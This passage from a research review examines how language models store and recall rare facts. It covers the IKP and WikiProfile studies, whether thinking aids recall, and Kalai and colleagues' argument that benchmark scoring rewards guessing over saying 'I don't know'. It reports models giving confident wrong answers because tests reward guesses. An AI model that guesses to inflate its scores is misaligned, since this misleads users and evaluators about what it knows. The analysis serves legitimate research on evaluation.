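Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by adding the release date to the equation:

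accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(parameters) + *c* × months

The densing law predicts that *c* is about 1.3 points a month. The fitted value was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li ran the same regression on the scores that companies publish for other tests. At a fixed size, models gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, which mixes knowledge with reasoning. They gained 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, but only ten models had usable scores.

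Li's result is the best evidence so far that recall of rare facts improves more slowly than headline scores. It is strong evidence against rapid gains but weaker evidence against slow ones, because the confidence interval extends up to 0.33 points a month. That is 4 points a year, nearly as much as doubling a model's size would add. When Li left out the six models with under a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.2 points a month and came close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

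Individual models can also depart from the average over 100 models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than half as many as the older DeepSeek V3, but it answered 44% of tier 6 correctly, compared with V3's 23%. The two gave almost the same share of wrong answers, so V4 Flash did not simply guess more. Li's line would put V4 Flash at 1.5 trillion parameters, five times its real size. DeepSeek evidently found a way for a smaller model to store or recall more rare facts, perhaps through its choice of training text.

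### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, and from Claude Opus 4 to 4.8

The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but the models' scores can still be compared over time. The table gives percentages for the versions that Li ran with thinking turned off. The model declined nearly all the remaining tier 6 questions.

| Model | All tiers | Tier 5 correct | Tier 6 correct | Tier 6 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
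| GPT-4 | 68.6 | 67 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 65.4 | 56 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2 | 82 | 47 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 75.8 | 80 | 44 | 26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7 | 66 | 27 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.0 | 60 | 23 | 20 |
| GPT-5.3 | 72.2 | 74 | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3 | 72 | 34 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 95 | 67 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.1 | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1 | 72 | 29 | 16 |
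| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5 | 77 | 33 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6 | 59 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 41 | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5 | 91 | 60 | 15 |

Progress was uneven. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4, and the four releases after GPT-5 all scored lower than GPT-5. Claude Opus improved up to version 4.6, then fell nearly 12 points in two releases.

Much of this movement reflects how often the models declined to answer, since declining more often lowers plain accuracy even if a model stores just as many facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% and scored 51.1%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that many facts. Opus 4.8 declined more than half of the tier 5 questions, so it might store anywhere from 41% to about 96% of the tier 5 answers.

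Li thinks that caution explains most of the late declines in the Opus line. That is plausible but unproven, because an abstention doesn't show what the model would have answered. Another of his measurements is consistent with a real loss of knowledge. Models that share the same underlying weights tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the tier 5 and 6 questions that both got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never gave the same wrong answer to the 22 questions that both got wrong, and neither did Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on 15. These samples are small, but they suggest that each newer model came from a substantially new training run, in which it could have learned a different set of facts.

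GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, released about a year apart, both tried to answer nearly every tier 6 question, so a change in how often they guess cannot explain the difference in their scores. GPT-4.1 got 47% right and GPT-5.5 got 67%, a gain of 20 points. The overall score rose by only 5 points, because both models were already close to 100% on the easiest tiers. An average across easy and hard questions can therefore understate progress on rare facts as well as overstate it.

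Li interprets the jump in score with GPT-5.5 as a sign that the model is larger. That may be right, but the study contains no other evidence of the model's size.

### Famous subjects with obscure dates

IKP also shows that a fact can be rarely documented even when its subject is well documented. Li compared questions about Wikidata entities that asked for a name with questions that asked for a year. For entities with articles in no more than five language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26%. For entities with articles in at least 16, the figures were 73% for names but only 47% for years. Every text about a famous bridge includes its name, but few say when it opened.

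Recall also depends on the type of subject. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals about 20 points more often than expected from the journals' prominence, and those of towns 31 points less often. Li suggests this is because bibliographies repeat journals' details many times, while a town's founding date usually appears in only one section of one article.

Among the 345 computer scientists, citations and a related index explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized a person. Researchers known for a widely used tool did much better than their citations would suggest. For example, every model recognized Tri Dao, who created the popular software FlashAttention and had about 3,000 citations in the database. After controlling for citations, Li found a recognition rate of 23% for researchers with common East Asian surnames and 45% for people with distinctive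 names. Recall seems to depend on how many documents state the particular fact and clearly attach it to the right name.

### The replication, and the unreliable size estimates

Li designed IKP to estimate the sizes of models whose parameter counts are secret, but these estimates are its weakest part. The first version, posted in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two LessWrong users, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious faults. First, the code subtracted a point for each wrong answer but then rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. The rounding raised the scores of small models that guess a lot, which flattened the line relating score to model size and inflated every size estimate at its upper end. Second, they flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong,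 including many about researchers who share a name. Fixing both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

Bojie Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days with no outside review, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models." The revised paper, the source of this section's figures, drops the penalty and removes 89 questions. Its range for GPT-5.5 is now 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Only two of the open-weight reference points have a trillion parameters or more, and the larger, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is a poor guide. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the estimate from the line is 181 billion using its scores without thinking and 2.2 trillion using its scores with thinking.

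Another method also gives little support for IKP's size estimates. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026), which measures how well models continue famous texts, estimates that one of OpenAI's small models has at least 12 billion parameters, while IKP estimated 137 billion. IKP's scores may also be imprecise. The instructions for its software, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), show GPT-4.1 scoring 63.9% in a sample run, while the paper reports 77.2%. If that sample is a real result, the scores of individual models are too uncertain to justify reporting them to a tenth of a percentage point.

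The flat time trend held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it separately for companies and model families, without the reference models, without the thinking versions, and with and without the rounding. The trend was always between -0.4 and 0.4 points a month, well below what the densing law predicts. Several of these checks used scores that penalize wrong answers, so the result does not depend on counting abstentions as errors.

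### More parameters without much more computation

A limit on facts per parameter matters less if adding parameters requires little extra computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. In IKP, accuracy across 41 mixture-of-experts models followed the total number of parameters (R² = 0.67) more closely than the number used for each token (R² = 0.41). Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of this gap arises because the number used for each token varies so little between models.

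Storing parameters less precisely also saves memory. Allen-Zhu and Li cut each parameter to 8 bits with no loss of facts, but at 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

An added lookup memory takes the idea behind experts further, using a large table of trained entries from which the model fetches a few for each token. The entries are parameters too, so the limit on bits per parameter still applies. But an entry that the model rarely fetches takes up memory and almost no computing time, so models could hold many more facts without becoming much slower, even if accuracy at a fixed total size never improved. However large the table was, it would still have to learn each fact from the few documents that state it.

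## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can also get a fact wrong even though its weights contain it. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but name the wrong band when asked which famous band played its first gig there. This example comes from Calderon and colleagues, who built a test called WikiProfile to measure storage and recall separately. They found that the leading models had stored nearly all the facts in the test but often failed to recall them.

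### How WikiProfile tests for a stored fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In the first, the model sees the article's text leading up to Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the second, it sees the same text followed by a question asking for the name. These passages are typically about 100 words long. They are used because a stored fact should be easiest to produce in the setting where the model learned it. Thinking is turned off so the model can't reason its way to the answer.

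Each model answers every question eight times, and it passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two questions.

The standard for knowing a fact is stricter. The model no longer sees the article, and it has to pass all four of another set of questions. Two give the band and ask for Paterson, and two give Paterson and ask for the band. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. The results sort facts into five profiles, shown here with the percentages for Gemini 3 Pro:

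| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required | 72.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 |

### What 13 models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with its grades on 98.2% of a sample. The first four columns of numbers below are percentages of all facts. The last column is the share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly, calculated from the first two columns.

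| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Direct recall of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
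| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall some facts they had encoded. These made up 26% to 34% of all the facts without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Most of their remaining errors were therefore recall failures.

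The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two questions, but it must pass all four knowledge questions to count as knowing the fact. A fairer comparison leaves out the knowledge questions that ask for the band, because the storage questions never do. GPT-5 passed both of the remaining questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, so it failed on about 17%, roughly half its failure rate when all four questions are required.

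The passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues screened out answers that looked guessable, but report no control using facts the models could not have seen in training. The true share of stored facts could therefore be somewhat below 95%.

They also conclude from Google's Gemma 3 models that a larger model stores more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. The first claim is clearly right, since encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The second is harder to accept, because the share of encoded facts that Gemma recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%, so size seems to help with recall too.

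Direct recall did not always improve in newer releases. It fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.2, but rose by about six points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, although the two Gemini models stored almost the same share of facts. For facts as well documented as these, score changes between recent releases may mostly reflect how well each model retrieves what it has stored.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

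Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Out of every 100 rare facts, it had not encoded about 5, and it had encoded about 35 that it could not directly recall.

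In the three smallest Gemma models, by contrast, the gap in recall was not much larger than the gap in encoding, because these models had failed to store so many rare facts. The main obstacle to answering questions about rare facts therefore seems to shift from storing them to recalling them as models grow, at least for facts that have a Wikipedia article.

The Oasis example illustrates the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, but 74% when the order was reversed. When the questions were multiple choice, though, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed ones, and the other four did about equally well in either order.

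Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the link in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. However, a model may answer correctly using only the direction it learned. A multiple-choice question lists Oasis among the options, so the model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk fits. A correct answer would then not show that the model had stored the reverse link.

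### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest for rare facts. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5. It also cut GPT-5's gap between ordinary and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

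It is surprising that thinking helps with a question like where a band first played, which requires no reasoning. Thinking might only make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. Calderon and colleagues reject this explanation for models trained to think, because those models' answers became more consistently right. It may hold for the Gemma models, which think only when a prompt tells them to. With thinking, they answered more questions right at least once, but fewer right nearly every time.

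Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two other explanations, using models whose thinking they could turn on and off. One is that generating extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, and on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, from 45.7% to 55.4%. Using the sentence once helped less, so the length of the text mattered. But beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made SimpleQA Verified results worse, and filler never fully matched real thinking.

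The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong answer when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model the related facts from that text, without the statement that gave away the answer. The model again named Birendra, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, related facts helped considerably more than filler.

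The facts that a model recalls while thinking can also be false. On SimpleQA Verified, the model answered correctly in 41.4% of attempts when every fact it had stated while thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

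Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not do their best thinking by default when recalling facts. The models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Ma and Hewitt also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can teach it to recall better. Such training can also make a model guess more often, so part of any increase in its score may come from guessing.

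### Recognizing an answer without producing it

Models are often better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traced how this gap develops during training. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures "Blue Striped Axzazari", and trained eight open-weight models on ten wordings of each. The models learned to confirm the invented facts before they could recall them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall of the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

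The leading models show a similar gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. But when Davidson and colleagues proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The gap was smaller for recent, widely reported events, where models could usually both give the right answer and verify a proposed one. For winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, models never became reliable at both.

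Confirming an answer takes much less information than producing it. For example, a model that has stored only the century of a town's founding can reject most wrong years. Recognizing an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored all of it. WikiProfile's encoding test gives stronger evidence because the model has to produce the answer, though with help from the passage.

Davidson and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort barely changed how often the leading models answered correctly. This seems to conflict with the large gains that Calderon and colleagues found from thinking. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from thinking at all, and extra thinking adds little. Thinking may also be less helpful for recalling basketball scores, because few related facts point to the exact numbers.

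In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which recall fails by giving 16 open-weight models the first token of the right answer and letting them finish it. For answers longer than one token, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors. Within a model family, larger models made fewer errors, but the hint fixed at least as large a share of them.

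Giving a model the first token of an answer also makes guessing easier. If the host city of the 1900 Olympics is known to start with "P", Paris is an obvious guess. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right start with a wrong one that suggested the same type of answer and to which the model assigned about the same probability. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored something about the answer, but the effect is too small to show that most of the corrected errors were failures of recall.

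*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, examined the probabilities that nine models assigned to possible first tokens of an answer. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given at least a 20% probability to tokens that could begin the right answer, and this share rose with model size. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and "Saint", "St" and other tokens that could begin it had a combined probability of about 50%. The model instead gave a wrong answer beginning with "Mos", because that was the most likely single token, at 31%.

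The high figure of 47% is misleading, because in about four-fifths of these cases the model chose a correct first token and then completed the answer wrongly. If the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model answers "Adam Levine", it counts as having had the right answer available, although Levine may have been its answer from the start. Cases like the cathedral, where the model chose a wrong first token over the right one, made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

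Later training can also damage recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on a specialist subject cut its accuracy on TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The model may still have stored the facts it could no longer recall, but the multiple-choice tests covered different facts, so the comparison can't establish this.

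### Why storage can still be the limit

Calderon and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that further gains in factual accuracy may come more from better use of stored facts than from larger models or more data. This appears to contradict Li, whose Incompressible Knowledge Probes link accuracy on rare facts closely to model size. Both can be right because the facts they tested differed greatly in rarity.

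WikiProfile's rare facts are not very rare. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably stored, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Every fact comes from the opening of a Wikipedia article, and developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training. Even the subjects of the least-viewed fifth of these articles are probably better documented than a computer scientist with 30 citations, who may appear only on a personal page and in a few papers. Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot reliably name both the field and one piece of work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. The model may never have stored facts this rare.

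Li's test does not measure storage separately, so some of its wrong answers must also be recall failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of tier 6 questions correctly without thinking and 46.4% with it. More frequent guessing may explain part of that increase, but probably not most of it, because guesses are rarely right on questions this hard. Such a large gain is unusual. Across 30 pairs of models, thinking raised the overall score by only 2.3 points on average, and in 12 of them it lowered the score or left it unchanged. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, as one would expect if models had stored many of the middle-tier facts but few of the rarest.

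The link between size and accuracy in Li's results probably reflects recall as well as storage, because the larger Gemma models were better at both. The link is therefore good evidence that larger models correctly answer more questions about rare facts, but weaker evidence that smaller models fail because they lack the space to store those facts.

Researchers could settle the question by putting WikiProfile's encoding questions to a model whose training text is public, using facts grouped by how many training documents state them, from one or two up to thousands. They would test recall of the same facts, with the same answers and pass mark. They would also need facts absent from the training text, to measure how often the model can guess the answer from the passage alone. If encoding stayed high for the rarest facts while recall fell, the main obstacle would be recall, but if both fell together,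 it would be storage. In the second case, repeating the test on models of several sizes would help show whether the models were too small to store the facts or the facts appeared too few times in training. The leading models' training text is private, so the nearest substitute would be to ask them to complete passages from web pages that state the facts in Li's tiers 5 to 7.

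## Why post-training changes how often models guess

When a model can't recall a fact, it can guess or decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models give such answers because pre-training produces a model that guesses, and post-training fails to stop the guessing because most tests reward it. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

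### Judging a statement and making one

The first step compares generating statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which the theory assumes contains no errors. The other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible false statements, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

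share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to everything it sorts as valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of sorting error. A false statement that the model sorts as valid has a probability above 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the task.

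The model can also sort true statements as errors. Suppose these missorted statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the sorting task. A calibrated model also gives a total probability of 30% to everything it sorts as an error. Each true statement in that group has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for very little of the 30%, and nearly all of it goes to false statements.

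Birthdays are the extreme case because a name does not reveal a date. For people who never appear in the training text, sorting true birthdays from false ones is no better than chance. Half of the statements end up in the wrong group, and doubling that share gives one, so nearly every birthday the model generates for these people is false. The term |V|/|E| has little effect here because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. By contrast, models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

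Pre-training keeps δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it sorts as valid, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the training text, and training makes that kind of adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pre-training but less well after reinforcement learning.

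### The share of facts seen once

A second theorem turns this into a number for facts that follow no pattern. Let *s* be the share of training statements that give a fact stated nowhere else in the training text, *m* the number of wrong answers to each question, and *N* the number of training statements. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

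Kalai and colleagues give the example of a training text in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. A model that has only been pre-trained should then answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly. With 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, their formula subtracts corrections of 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, giving a minimum of 18%. With only one million statements, the correction for sample size is much larger, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%.

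The rule is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it. The share of items that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The theorem therefore predicts errors about people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, not about those whose birthdays appear once.

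The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20.1% in the example, which is the rate for a model that recalls every birthday it has seen even once and gives a random date for everyone else. Real models retain much less. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, even 100 exposures were too few for a model to store facts at its full capacity. Error rates on rare facts before post-training could therefore be far above the minimum.

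The theorem also assumes that people ask about each subject in proportion to how often the training text mentions it, so most questions would be about famous people. A test of obscure subjects should produce a much higher error rate than the 20% in the example.

### Assumptions, abstention and objections

For simplicity, the theory also assumes that the facts are random and independent of one another, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the training text consists of questions with valid replies. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic, but expect more errors where it doesn't hold.

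"I don't know" counts as a valid reply, but the problem remains however many such replies the training text contains. A calibrated model declines questions as often as the people who wrote the text did, and their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's. A model that always declined would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, and its large δ would reduce the guaranteed minimum error rate to zero.

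Kalai and colleagues argue, against several earlier writers, that hallucinations are inevitable only for models fresh from pre-training. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Post-training can likewise reduce errors by giving up calibration. The theorem therefore explains why a model guesses at the start of post-training, but it doesn't limit how far post-training can reduce guessing.

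References to books and papers are harder for the theorem to explain. Publications usually appear in several places, such as a journal, a personal page and other papers' reference lists, so few of them should be singletons. Yet models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues answer that the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is a fair defense of the theorem, but it means the share of facts seen once can't explain most errors about facts that appear in a handful of documents. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the predicted link between errors, singletons and calibration.

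### Why guessing pays on most tests

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Guessing therefore earns a higher average score than saying "I don't know", however unsure the model is.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so even there a guess may earn more than "I don't know."

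Two small OpenAI models show how much this can distort a comparison. The researchers gave both of them SimpleQA, first in the ordinary way and then with an added statement that abstaining would earn nothing, so the models should make their best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
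| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary test, the older o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was 1.6 points more accurate, so it evidently knew at least as much as o4-mini all along. Adding one instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points, which is more than many new releases gain.

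### A penalty that matches a confidence threshold

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Correct answers still earn one point and abstentions zero. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth this much on average:

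*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 3 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining, a model that is 80% confident should answer, because answering earns 0.2 points on average. At 60% confidence, it should abstain, because answering loses 0.6 points on average. The two choices have the same expected score at 75%. A test can create the same incentive without penalizing wrong answers by giving 0.75 points for each abstention.

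Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that each question state the penalty. The right amount of caution depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm and a wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit could do a lot. If a test does not state its penalty, the model has no information about how cautious to be, and no single level of caution suits every test.

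Today's models still guess too often when told the penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers told four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, what an abstention was worth. The models declined more often as the confidence threshold for answering rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They answered too many questions on which their chance of being right was below the threshold.

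OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that better knowledge or search can't solve the problem without new scoring rules, because accuracy will never reach 100%. Some questions have no findable answer, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess whenever a search fails. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Tests with stated penalties are therefore less like ordinary use than tests without them. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined also ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess 1810."

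The argument proves that guessing raises scores on most tests, but showing that those scores make companies' models guess would require evidence about how the companies choose and train them. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample. OpenAI released it while accuracy was still the usual headline number, even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, so a company can evidently choose to resist the incentive.

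### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also encourage guessing by introducing new facts. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning a model on new information can lower its hallucination rate at first, but the rate later rises.

A likely reason for the rise is that the training rewards the model for stating facts its weights don't contain. If a fine-tuning example includes a question about a painter's birthplace and the weights don't contain the answer, the model can only learn to name a place without a basis for it. It may then do the same for other painters. If this explanation is right, the safest examples are questions the model can already answer, plus some it can't that have "I don't know" as the target.

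Fine-tuning can also damage recall, as it did in experiments by Davidson and colleagues and in *Knowing but Not Saying*. A model that recalls less must either guess or decline on more questions, so it can give more wrong answers even if it is no more willing to guess than before.

### PersonQA and reasoning models

The best-known example of a newer model that hallucinated more comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people. In April 2025, OpenAI published results for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, next to those for the older o1. Willison (2025) reproduced the figures on a programming blog, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. The first two columns below are OpenAI's, and the others follow from them:

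| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Correct when it answered | Hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% | 75% |

OpenAI calls the second column the hallucination rate. It appears to be a share of all questions, because if both columns covered only attempted questions, each row would add up to 100%.

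Headlines focused on the share of questions answered wrongly, which rose from 16% with o1 to 33% with o3. Accuracy also rose, by 12 points, and the share of questions left unanswered fell by 29 points. So o3 answered far more often than o1, and its additional answers were wrong more often than right. It could probably recall more facts and also guessed more, but the published figures can't show how much each contributed. Its net score was 26, slightly below o1's 31.

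The PersonQA result is weak evidence for the common view that reasoning training makes models hallucinate, because o1 was a reasoning model too. Among other reasoning models, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini declined under 3%. Reasoning models can therefore differ widely in caution, and the difference must come from other parts of their training.

OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, use a measure that can't be compared with PersonQA. According to the website AIgazine, the GPT-5.2 card used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the replies. With thinking on, the share of replies with at least one major error was 7.3% for GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of individual claims that were wrong was 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%. GPT-5.2's lower error rates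 are a real improvement for ordinary users. But most conversations are not about obscure facts, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the models guess about them.

### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared the confidence of five open-weight models before and after post-training. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. A single very unlikely token lowers this mean a lot. Each model made between 38 and 104 confident errors before post-training and 10 to 35 times as many afterwards.

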